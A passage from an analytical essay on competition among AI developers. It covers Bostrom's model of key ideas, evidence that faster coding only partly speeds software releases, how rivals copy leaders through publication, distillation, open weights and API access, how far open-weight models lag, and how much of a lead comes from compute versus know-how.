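The elasticity can also differ between making a product and using it. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, a paper on economic development by Charles Jones, treats inputs as complements in production, so a problem at one point in the chain can sharply reduce output. But consumers substitute easily between finished goods, which makes the economy depend disproportionately on its most productive firms. AI customers can likewise use one company's model for code and another's for video. In the example, they would take the ten from A and the three from B. A developer with one outstanding skill can therefore win many customers while it trails overall.

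### Bostrom's model of key ideas

Multiplication also affects how much a developer gains from being large. Bostrom gives a small model of this in a note to his paper on openness. Suppose that building an advanced AI requires k key ideas, and that a researcher finds each of them at a rate of r per year, independently of the others. (This r is a rate of discovery and is unrelated to the r in the formula above.)

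To get the chance that a researcher working alone finds a particular idea within y years, divide the period into m short intervals. The chance of finding the idea in one interval is about ry/m, so the chance of missing it in all of them is (1 − ry/m)^m. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches e^(−ry). The chance of finding the idea is therefore

p = 1 − e^(−ry)

and the chance of finding all k ideas is p^k. This has the same form as Kremer's product, with k tasks that each have quality p.

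A group of n researchers who tell each other everything finds ideas n times as fast. Its chance of having any one idea is

q = 1 − e^(−rny)

and its chance of having all of them is q^k. The group is therefore (q/p)^k times as likely as the lone researcher to succeed within the period.

If ry is 0.1 and the group has ten members, the lone researcher's chance of finding a given idea, p, is 9.5%, and the group's chance, q, is 63%. When only one idea is needed, the group is about 6.6 times as likely to succeed. The ratio is below ten because some of the members' work duplicates what others have already found. When three ideas are needed, the group has a 25% chance and the lone researcher has less than one chance in a thousand, a ratio of about 290.

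Most of that advantage comes from sharing ideas rather than from the number of people. If ten researchers work on the three-idea problem without sharing their findings, the chance that at least one of them gets all three ideas is only 0.9%. If they share, the chance rises to 25%.

In Bostrom's closed case, every developer has to make all the discoveries itself, so a large group benefits from its size on each one. He expects the chance of winning to rise more than proportionally with group size, unless the successful design turns out to be extremely simple (a small k in the model). In the open case, everyone publishes, and whoever adds the last idea to the shared stock wins. A group of ten is then about ten times as likely as a lone researcher to be first, an advantage proportional to its size and far below 290. The figure of 6.6 is lower still because it compares their chances of finding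 the idea by a deadline, regardless of who is first. Bostrom concludes that openness would help small groups if there were already enough computing power and only an algorithmic idea was missing.

He calls the model "too simple to be realistic". It leaves out the time large groups spend coordinating, the large differences in ability between researchers, the way one idea often leads to the next, and the compute needed to test ideas in AI. The ratio of 290 also depends heavily on the deadline. If the deadline is ten times as far away, so that ry is 1, the group is only about four times as likely to have all three ideas, although it will usually have got them much earlier.

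The model is more useful for showing the effect of a leak. If two of the three ideas become public, the group's advantage falls from a factor of 290 to 6.6. A large developer's lead could then shrink very quickly even if its own work got no worse. Even in 2016, Bostrom noted that ideas spread through publication and through staff and interns moving between companies.

### Faster coding and the rest of software production

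Software development is a good place to look for weak parts because the work has several stages and AI has sped up the first the most. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, using Microsoft's internal records and traces in public code to date each developer's first use of an AI tool. It matched each of them with a developer who had not adopted the tool and had been similarly active on the same date one year earlier. A comparison with the same year would have been less reliable because developers with no visible AI use might have been using it privately.

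The economists compared each developer's weekly output with that developer's average over the 11 weeks before adoption. Their preferred estimates are for weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the initial experimenting was over. The table shows the increases for three kinds of tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that write code under the developer's supervision; and agents that complete a task on their own. A commit is a saved set of related changes, a pull request is a proposal to merge changes into a project, and a release is a packaged version of the software.

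| Increase after adoption (%) | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228 | 741 | 658 |
| Files changed | 51 | 187 | 52 |
| Commits | 36 | 109 | 34 |
| Pull requests | 11 | 65 | 72 |
| Projects worked on | 14 | 26 | 14 |
| Releases | 10 | 20 | – |

Demirer and colleagues' main result is that the three tools together raise coding activity, measured in commits, by as much as 180%, the number of projects by 50%, and releases by 30%. They attribute the smaller increases in projects and releases to the fact that people still have to review the code, integrate it and decide when to publish.

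Part of the gap between 180% and 30% comes from how commits and releases were counted. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that independent agents add to the commit figure but not to the release figure, because they cannot publish software themselves. Without these agents, the drop is from 145% to 30%, which is still large. The release figures are also less certain than the others. They cover only the minority of sampled developers who had published a release in the weeks before adoption, and the estimated effect was 29% for users of Claude Code but close to zero for users of OpenAI's Codex.

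People may also adopt a tool just when they are about to be busy. To check this, the study measured what happened after developers adopted two products that do not use AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect, but commits rose 23% after developers adopted Docker, which packages software so that it runs on any machine. Some of that rise may have come from Docker making developers more productive, so 23% is probably the most this bias could add. It would explain only a modest part of the 109% for supervised agents.

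### How tight is the bottleneck?

Demirer and colleagues also estimate an elasticity of substitution. In their model, each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort, using a formula like the one for A and B. They fit the model to the autocomplete results because autocomplete directly helps only with writing code. In the best fit, the elasticity is 0.25 (r = −3), and a 1% increase in one stage's output raises the next stage's output by 0.75%.

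These numbers imply a very tight limit on how much extra code can raise releases. In the fitted model, the tripling of code that came with autocomplete raises releases by about 9%, and an unlimited supply of code would raise them by only about 9.5%. If a stage depended equally on earlier output and new human effort, unlimited earlier output could add at most 26% to what the stage produces. Developer A reaches the same limit in the table above, where its strength of ten gives it only 1.26 at r = −3.

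The estimate of 0.25 is less certain than the increases themselves, because it assumes the same elasticity at every stage, and the study describes the result as suggestive. The supervised agents also raise the numbers of files, commits and pull requests about three times as much as the fitted model predicts from extra code alone, probably because they help with those later stages directly. Fewer bottlenecks follow a late stage, so improving one can add more to final output than a much larger improvement in writing code.

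Other research finds a much smaller effect even on coding. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) covers 160,000 developers and uses a classifier to detect Python functions written by AI. It estimates that AI wrote 29% of these functions in the United States and raised online code contributions by 3.6%. That figure seems to describe programmers as a whole, including many who used little AI, whereas Demirer and colleagues measure people who adopted particular tools. They also average each person's percentage change, so someone who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as someone who goes from 50 to 100. For the most active quarter of developers in their study, the effects of the three tools on commits add up to about 90%, half the headline figure. Engineers at a leading AI company are probably more like that quarter than like the average GitHub user.

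The study is good evidence that a large gain in coding can shrink before it reaches the final product, but its numbers may not apply to AI companies. It covers public projects, while AI companies do most of their work on internal software. They can also benefit from a program immediately, without publishing it, if it runs a better experiment. But their experiments need chips and people who can interpret the results, and economists disagree about how far compute can replace researchers. Coding gains could therefore shrink less or more at an AI company than they did on GitHub.

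The bottleneck can also ease as people change how they work. Demirer and colleagues hold human effort at the later stages fixed when they calculate the limits, but a programmer who writes less code has more time to review it. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds this effect to Kremer's model. In this version, the qualities of the tasks multiply, and a worker whose task is automated spends the time on the remaining ones. If a worker divides the week equally between four tasks, quality is proportional to time, and a machine takes over one task at the same quality as before, the worker has a third more time for each of the other three. Output then rises by a factor of (4/3)³, or about 2.4. Real tasks will rarely improve that much with extra time, but the example shows why automating one task changes the value of automating the next. Automating several tasks together may be worthwhile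 even when automating any one of them alone is not.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI is more likely to carry out a step in a job if it also carries out the neighbouring steps. The paper's model predicts larger gains where the steps that suit AI are next to each other. By that reasoning, a developer whose models can write code, test it and fix the errors in one run would gain more than one whose models are equally good at three unconnected steps.

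## How fast do rivals copy or buy what the leader has?

How long a lead in one component lasts depends on how easily rivals can get it too. They can read about a method, hire people who know it, train on the leader's outputs, download or steal a finished model, or pay to use one. A published method helps a rival build its own version. A rival that copies a model can use it but doesn't gain the skill to build the next one, and the seller can end paid access.

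### Publication and staff moves

Rivals can learn ideas from a publication, but they still have to do the engineering themselves. AlphaFold 2 is Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), for example, a small academic team built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months, although DeepMind had revealed little more than the outline of its design. RoseTTAFold was less accurate, scoring 80.3% on one measure against AlphaFold 2's 90.2%, though by a rough estimate the academics used only about half as much compute. Just knowing that something works helps rivals decide where to put their effort.

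People who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them, such as which experiments failed. Companies rarely reveal what a new hire brought, so it is hard to measure how fast knowledge spreads this way. Some researchers leave the largest developers for smaller ones, for example OpenAI for the French company Mistral. But Epoch AI puts the pay of junior research scientists at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and at $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Even adjusted for lower prices in China, the American salaries are about twice as high, so staff moves may well help the leaders more than the followers.

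Epoch AI doubts that publication and staff moves together can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute, because the leaders also read what everyone else publishes. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would have to train a model with it. That might take three months, during which the leader would also be improving.

### How DeepSeek followed o1

In the best-known case of fast copying, DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, four months after OpenAI previewed o1, the first such model, in September 2024. Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering. R1 was open-weight, meaning anyone could download it. Open-weight developers had needed more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which tracks models on a programming test called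 WeirdML. A plausible reason is that o1's advance was mostly a training method, while GPT-4 owed more to the size of its training run.

DeepSeek may also have used much less compute. Epoch AI estimates that R1's training took 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and o1's about ten times as many. The o1 figure is a guess that assumes OpenAI built the model on GPT-4o and that the extra training for reasoning took relatively little compute.

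Other developers followed within months. Epoch AI's article repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI announced it. Even if the rumour is true, Anthropic was probably more than two weeks behind, because OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it.

R1 matched a leader on benchmarks but was not as useful. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, which is surely an exaggeration. They contrast R1 with two Chinese open-weight models of 2026, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, which they consider capable of many of the coding tasks that Anthropic's customers pay for. By that standard, open-weight developers needed well over a year after R1 to turn a copied method into a competitive product.

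### Distillation

A developer can also learn from a rival's finished model. It sends the model many questions, saves the answers, discards the bad ones and trains its own model to imitate the rest. People in the industry call this distillation, though the word originally referred only to training a student model on the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to each possible next token.

Distillation requires little data compared with pretraining. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family using 800,000 examples, or about 4 billion tokens. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of training on Claude's outputs. It alleges that MiniMax alone had at least 10 million exchanges with the model. If each exchange contained 10,000 tokens, which is an outside guess, the total would be 100 billion tokens, or 25 times what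 DeepSeek used to distil R1. The accusation comes from a competitor of the three companies.

DeepSeek's experiment suggests how much ability transfers. The scores below are percentages on AIME (competition mathematics), MATH (a broader and easier set of mathematics problems) and GPQA (hard science questions). A model's active parameters are those it uses for each token.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
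|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The smallest student kept 86% of R1's score on MATH but little more than a third of its score on AIME, so its MATH score alone would greatly overstate how much it had learned. Distilled models generally have this problem because their makers can concentrate on the skills that popular benchmarks measure. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, training a student to imitate another model's mathematics even made it worse at unrelated tasks.

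Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs by a factor of several, though probably not ten. Good reasoning across many kinds of task also seems to require reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, so the follower still has to build the practice tasks and pay for that training. Distillation mainly helps a follower catch up, and a follower that wants to overtake the teacher needs something the teacher lacks.

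### Can AI systems trade parts directly?

Distillation copies behaviour through text. A more direct way would be to move knowledge or a skill from inside one AI system to another. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about risks from AI, disagreed about how easy this would be while debating whether one AI project could suddenly pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky expected AI systems to have such different architectures that one could not use what another had learned. Hanson expected standardisation to make such transfers easier. If projects can trade parts, one that is ahead in a single part can sell it and get other parts from rivals. Otherwise each project has to develop every part itself, and its discoveries take longer to spread.

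A 2023 retrospective on the debate's predictions favoured Hanson on this point. It noted that engineers routinely adapt networks trained on text or images to other tasks, and can extend a language model to handle images without great difficulty. Averaging the parameters of two image generators with the same architecture and training data can even produce a sensible blend of the two.

Several commenters disputed the verdict. One thought that developers mostly retrain their systems from scratch, as Yudkowsky's view would predict. Another thought it nearly impossible to transfer knowledge between two language models, except by training one on the other's outputs. Others replied with cases where averaging had worked for language models too, but those models had started from the same parameters and shared their early training, unlike rival companies' models. Another suggestion was that developers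 rarely combine language models because most are trained on much the same text, so combining them would add little.

The commenters seem to be closer to right about the inside of the models, but Hanson's prediction has been more accurate for the products around them. Rival language models all read and write ordinary text, which serves as the common standard he expected. A developer can distil a model without knowing its architecture, and a programming tool can replace one company's model with another's.

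### Open weights and theft

When a developer releases a model's weights, rivals get the whole trained model at once and can modify it however they like. The developer cannot take it back. Rivals do not necessarily get the training data or the methods, so an open-weight release helps them less in building a successor.

Rivals can use this route only if the owner releases its models openly, and owners change their minds. Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in July 2024, before Meta moved towards closed ones, according to Epoch AI's article. Baidu moved from closed models towards open ones after DeepSeek released R1. Alibaba releases most of its models openly but keeps its best ones closed.

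A rival could steal a model that its owner never meant to release. The stolen weights would immediately bring the rival level with the leader in capability, if it had enough chips to run them. Stolen code and training recipes would take longer to use but would help for longer. History suggests that a thief's gains are limited by access to the other resources needed to use what was stolen. Soviet spies stole the design of the American plutonium bomb, but the Soviet Union tested its copy four years after the Americans tested theirs, largely because it had to find uranium and build the plants to make plutonium.

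### Buying access: the case of Cursor

The fastest legal route is to buy access through an API, which lets one company's software send requests to another company's model. A customer can start using a new model the day the seller offers it, but doesn't own the capability, and the seller can withdraw it.

Cursor, a popular programming tool, relied on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, and let programmers choose between them. In June 2026 SpaceX agreed to buy the company behind Cursor for $60 billion in shares, and it completed the purchase in August (The Indian Express, *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models*, 2026). The purchase made Cursor, a customer of these developers, part of a competitor.

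On 28 August OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and provide no new models before then. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that the company was not confident SpaceX would keep to the terms of service. OpenAI pointed out that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI, by then part of SpaceX, had violated them.

OpenAI extended Cursor's access on the day of the deadline instead of cutting it off, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. By then SpaceX had renamed Cursor Grok Build, after its own programming tool. According to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, Grok Build will offer the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, and the agreement contains stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. The protections on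 outputs are important because a company needs outputs for distillation.

Neither company has explained the reversal. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats guesses from the news site TechCrunch: OpenAI may have wanted the revenue before selling its shares to the public, and SpaceX may hope to rent data centres to OpenAI as it does to Anthropic. Clubic stresses that these guesses are unconfirmed.

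The threat does not seem to have hurt Cursor much. Michael Truell, one of its founders and now a SpaceX executive, said that OpenAI's models handled about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. He had an obvious motive to play down the loss, but Cursor also offered models from Anthropic and Google. If OpenAI kept to its August statement, Cursor's users waited about three months for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in early September. A buyer with several good suppliers can manage without one of them, but it would be in a much worse position if one supplier were far ahead of the others.

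SpaceX also got Cursor's technology. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that SpaceX's command-line tool now uses Cursor's software to coordinate its coding agents. SpaceX therefore had a popular harness inside its own product about three and a half months after it completed the purchase, though the harness did not give it a better model.

### How far behind are the followers?

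The best measurements of lag compare open-weight models with closed ones, which usually hold the lead. They also give some indication of how far Chinese developers lag, because those developers make most of the strongest open-weight models. Epoch AI measures the lag in general capability with its index, the ECI. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested cyber skills (finding and exploiting weaknesses in software) in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists newer results for cyber skills and for a test in which models look at photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

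| What the test measures | Open-weight models | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General capability (Epoch AI) | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| General capability (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cyber skills (AISI) | January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Cyber skills (AISI) | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Visual reasoning about furniture (Epoch AI) | Reported in September 2026 | About 7 months |
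| Cyber skills (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3, reported in October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The lag in general capability depends a good deal on how one measures it. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and Epoch AI gives it a score of 151.6. Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.5, had taken the lead five months earlier, on 18 November 2025. But Kimi K2.6 also scores higher than GPT-5, which came out in August 2025 and scores 150.0. An open-weight developer that started trying to match GPT-5 on its release day and succeeded with Kimi K2.6 would have taken more than eight months.

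Epoch AI uses the shorter way of counting, and its rule for ties also shortens the lag. It refits the index many times on random samples of the benchmark results, and treats an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the samples. If it required the open model to score higher in the main estimate, the average lag in early 2026 would be six months instead of four. The gap in scores averaged 8 points, which suggests a similar lag of about seven months at the recent rate of progress of 14 points a year.

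The increase from three months to four is too small to show that closed models are pulling away. The earlier gap was about 7 points, which is at the low end of the 90% interval for the newer gap (7 to 11 points).

AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on computer networks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the simulations weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, but the difference would fit with open-weight developers catching up first on short, well-defined tasks.

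AISI's results suggest that the cyber gap narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026. Epoch AI's later figure of six to seven months doesn't prove the gap widened again, since the tests differ. AISI warns that GLM-5.2 matched models from before April 2026, when GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill AISI had seen. The time open-weight developers needed to match Opus 4.6 may not be a good guide to how long they will need to match those two.

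A follower can also catch up in general but remain behind in a particular field. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Ten weeks later, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on important benchmarks. Axios takes this as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. But when the British institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 on offensive cyber tasks, it was far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The release therefore did not refute Amodei's estimate, which was about cyber skills.

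Public benchmarks probably make followers look closer to the leader than they are. An online analysis, *How far behind are open models*, compares these benchmarks with private tests, which developers cannot prepare for, and concludes that the public ones underestimate the gap by a factor of almost two. The private tests may exaggerate the gap somewhat, because testers often run Chinese models on other companies' servers to keep the questions secret, and some of those servers may run the models badly.

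All these figures measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this from the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. The two are equal only if the follower improves at the leader's pace. A developer that is four months behind today but improves at half the leader's speed will need eight months to reach the leader's present level, and the leader will have improved further by then.

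### How long does anyone stay in front?

Closed developers catch up with each other faster than open-weight developers catch up with them. The table shows which company had the highest public score in Epoch AI's data from August 2025 to late May 2026. It leaves out models that only extended their company's existing lead.

| Took the lead on | Company | Model | ECI | Time in front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
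| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 103 days |
| 18 November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.5 | 23 days |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.2 | 70 days |
| 19 February 2026 | Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 14 days |
| 5 March 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.7 | At least 84 days |

The lead passed from one company to another four times in three and a half months. Some of the score gaps behind these changes, such as the one between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro, are within the index's margin of error.

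Anthropic does not appear in the table, although most of its models were relatively strong at software. It came closest on 5 February 2026, when it released Opus 4.6, which scored 155.3. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex the same day, which scored 155.9.

Bostrom estimated that the leader in earlier technology races was typically a few months to a few years ahead. The Soviet atomic bomb came four years after the American one, at the long end of that range. The United States launched its first satellite less than four months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Open-weight models lag by a period towards the short end of the range, and the gaps between the leading companies are often less than a few months.

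The comparison is imperfect because nobody could hide a satellite in orbit, whereas the measured lags leave out models that AI developers keep private. Epoch AI warns that it may understate the gap for this reason. Rivals also cannot distil a model until they have access to it. If the leader waits three months to release a model and followers then need four months of access to copy it, they will match it seven months after the leader built it, but the public record will show a lag of four months.

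## How much of a lead is computing power and how much is know-how?

Bostrom predicted in 2016 that developers with the same algorithms would differ mainly in computing power and data, and there is now enough evidence to test this. He thought a single small group was unlikely to get most of the world's computing power, because money buys it and many companies and countries already own some. But he thought a small group could gain a large lead from a breakthrough in algorithms, which depends more on luck.

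Developers have different algorithms, but copy many of each other's methods within months. If Bostrom was roughly right, differences in compute should already explain much of the difference between models.

### What 809 models show

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested this on 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025. They took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects, and fitted this equation:

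Y = β₀ + β log(c) + δ + ν + ε

Y is the logarithm of a model's odds of answering a question correctly. If the model gets a share y of the questions right (after an adjustment for lucky guesses), Y is ln(y/(1 − y)), which is 0 for a score of 50%, 1.1 for 75% and 2.2 for 90%. This scale is useful because percentages level off as they approach 100, while the log-odds rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute.

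The term β log(c) is the contribution of compute. Mertens and colleagues estimate c, the number of arithmetic operations in training, as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The slope β is the rise in log-odds when compute increases tenfold. Across all the models it is 0.79, enough to raise a model from 50% to 69%.

The term δ has one value for each of the study's three periods and measures progress that all developers share. The term ν has one value for each developer and measures the private methods, good data and engineering skill called "secret sauce" in the title. The term ε is the amount by which an individual model does better or worse than the other terms predict. The constant β₀ only sets the starting level.

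Dividing an effect by the slope gives the power of ten by which compute would have to be multiplied to match it. The effect for the last period is 0.69 and the slope is 0.79, so shared progress since the first period was equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5.

On this accounting, compute was responsible for 77% of the performance of the best model in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and 88% for the best model in the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Both percentages depend on the amount of compute chosen as the starting point, because a logarithmic scale has no natural zero. The change from one model to another does not depend on this starting point. The table divides two such changes, measured in log-odds, among the four terms.

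| Source of the change | Best models: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest models above 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| The developer's own know-how | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| The individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6% between the two best models, and by this estimate the extra compute alone would have raised it by more than that. A developer with better algorithms but much less compute would have had little chance of producing the top model.

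The study shows that know-how differs between developers, and the differences look large. Nvidia and Microsoft got about 61 times as much out of their compute as the small developers that serve as the baseline, while DeepSeek got only 2.3 times as much. But the estimates are too uncertain to show which of the companies that usually compete for the overall lead has more know-how. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI come out at roughly 9 to 13 times the baseline, and none of the three is statistically distinguishable from it.

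Models from the same developer differ almost as much. Among the ten main developers, a model at the 90th percentile got 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th, after adjusting for developer and period. Some of that spread probably comes from fine-tuning, because most of the 809 models are versions of 211 base models, and a version usually has the same compute figure as its base. Even so, developers evidently cannot rely on their know-how to work equally well every time.

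### Why small models show more know-how

The right-hand column of the table compares the smallest models from major developers that scored at least 15%. Nvidia's Minitron 4B used a fiftieth of the compute of Google's older Flan-UL2 and scored slightly higher. Shared progress and the developers' own know-how contributed about equally to the difference in compute.

Mertens and colleagues suggest that experiments are easier to repeat on small models, and that the same percentage saving is smaller in absolute terms on them. Their direct test of whether developers of smaller models are more efficient was too imprecise to confirm a difference. The two columns would also differ even if know-how mattered equally at every model size, because picking the highest scorer of each period favours very large training runs, while picking the smallest model that passes a threshold favours efficient models.

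Small models can also learn from large ones, and the compute formula leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the early example of DistilBERT, a distilled model that kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text that other models had generated, so some of its sixtyfold advantage probably comes from compute that isn't included in any model's total.

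### The compute figures behind the result

The case for compute at the frontier depends heavily on an uncertain estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute. OpenAI has not published the figure, so Mertens and colleagues used an outside website's estimates of the model's size and training data, which give about 4 × 10²⁷ operations.

Other evidence suggests that GPT-4.5 used much less compute than the study estimates. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* puts its pretraining compute at ten times GPT-4's, and Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect as saying the company was "aiming for another 10x jump". Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* puts the next hundredfold step after GPT-4 at 10²⁷ operations, which implies that GPT-4 used on the order of 10²⁵. GPT-4.5 would then have used around 10²⁶, a fortieth of the study's figure. The lower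 figure also fits the regression results better. With the study's figure, GPT-4.5 does much worse than its compute would predict (the −1.3 in the table), but with the lower one that shortfall almost disappears.

Mertens and colleagues checked for this problem by repeating the analysis without the 16 models that depended on this website, and again found that compute contributed most. The best remaining model in the last period was DeepSeek V3, which scored 73.2%. But their figure for V3's training compute, about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, is 16 times Epoch AI's estimate for R1, which DeepSeek built on top of V3. This is probably because the formula counts all 671 billion of V3's parameters, although the model uses only 37 billion for each token.

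The slope is also uncertain. It is 1.10 for the smaller models from major developers and 0.47 for the larger ones, so extra compute may help less at the frontier than the overall slope of 0.79 implies. The next table estimates compute's share of the improvement since Llama 2 70B under different assumptions. The estimates are rough because each changes only the number being tested and keeps the rest of the regression fixed.

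| Best model in the last period | Training compute (operations) | Slope | Gain from compute | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (the study's figures) | 4 × 10²⁷ | 0.79 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 4 × 10²⁷ | 0.47 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 10²⁶ | 0.79 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 10²⁶ | 0.47 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 (the study's figures) | 6 × 10²⁵ | 0.79 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 0.79 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

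(The paper prints a total of 2.5 for DeepSeek V3, but the two scores imply 1.8.)

Compute probably explains between two-fifths and two-thirds of the gain to GPT-4.5, and about a third of the gain to DeepSeek V3. On the lower figures, DeepSeek came within about 11 percentage points of GPT-4.5 with a twenty-fifth of the compute. Know-how can apparently bring a developer with much less compute close to the frontier, at least on an exam of this kind.

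### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

The study ended just as the relation between training compute and performance was changing. Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models because they had no data on the compute these models use while working through a problem. When they included these models, compute mattered less at the frontier but was still the largest factor.

OpenAI released GPT-5 about six months after GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 probably used less training compute but was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for all later training. New kinds of reinforcement learning then let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer could match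 a model that cost $202 million to train by spending $22 million.

A developer with the new method could therefore match one that had ten times the compute but only the old method. The method was unusually valuable know-how, but DeepSeek had a working version within four months of OpenAI's first preview.

Scaling worked for GPT-4.5 in the narrow sense. tmychow compared it with the trend across Meta's Llama 3 models and found that it did at least as well as its pretraining compute predicted. But rivals had found ways to improve their models with less compute. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the news site Transformer that he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

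Other developers had similar experiences. The largest training runs grew about fivefold a year, yet in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more and did not clearly beat its rivals.

Compute still mattered to OpenAI. Its spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* summarises media reports indicating that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI lacked the time, data and spare compute to apply the new training method to a model as large as GPT-4.5. It expected OpenAI to return to larger runs with GPT-6, once the company had learned to scale up the method.

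Estimating compute by multiplying parameters by tokens leaves out the compute used for experiments. If a company runs a thousand experiments to find a better training method, the regression counts the improvement as know-how, even though a company with fewer chips could not have found it. Compute and know-how are therefore harder to separate than the equation suggests.

### What a year of better know-how is worth

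Researchers usually measure progress in know-how by how fast the compute needed for a given level of performance falls. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses the equation

C = k log(F) + b

where C is the model's capability score, F is its training compute and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. To find k, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within each generation of Meta's Llama. Meta trained these with the same methods, so the differences in capability should come from compute alone. On average k was 0.168, with natural logarithms. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

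This result depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 models alone imply a factor of 4 a year, the Llama 3.1 models alone imply a factor of 20, and the full uncertainty range is 1 to 50. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gave an older estimate of about 3 a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a factor of 16 to 60 a year.

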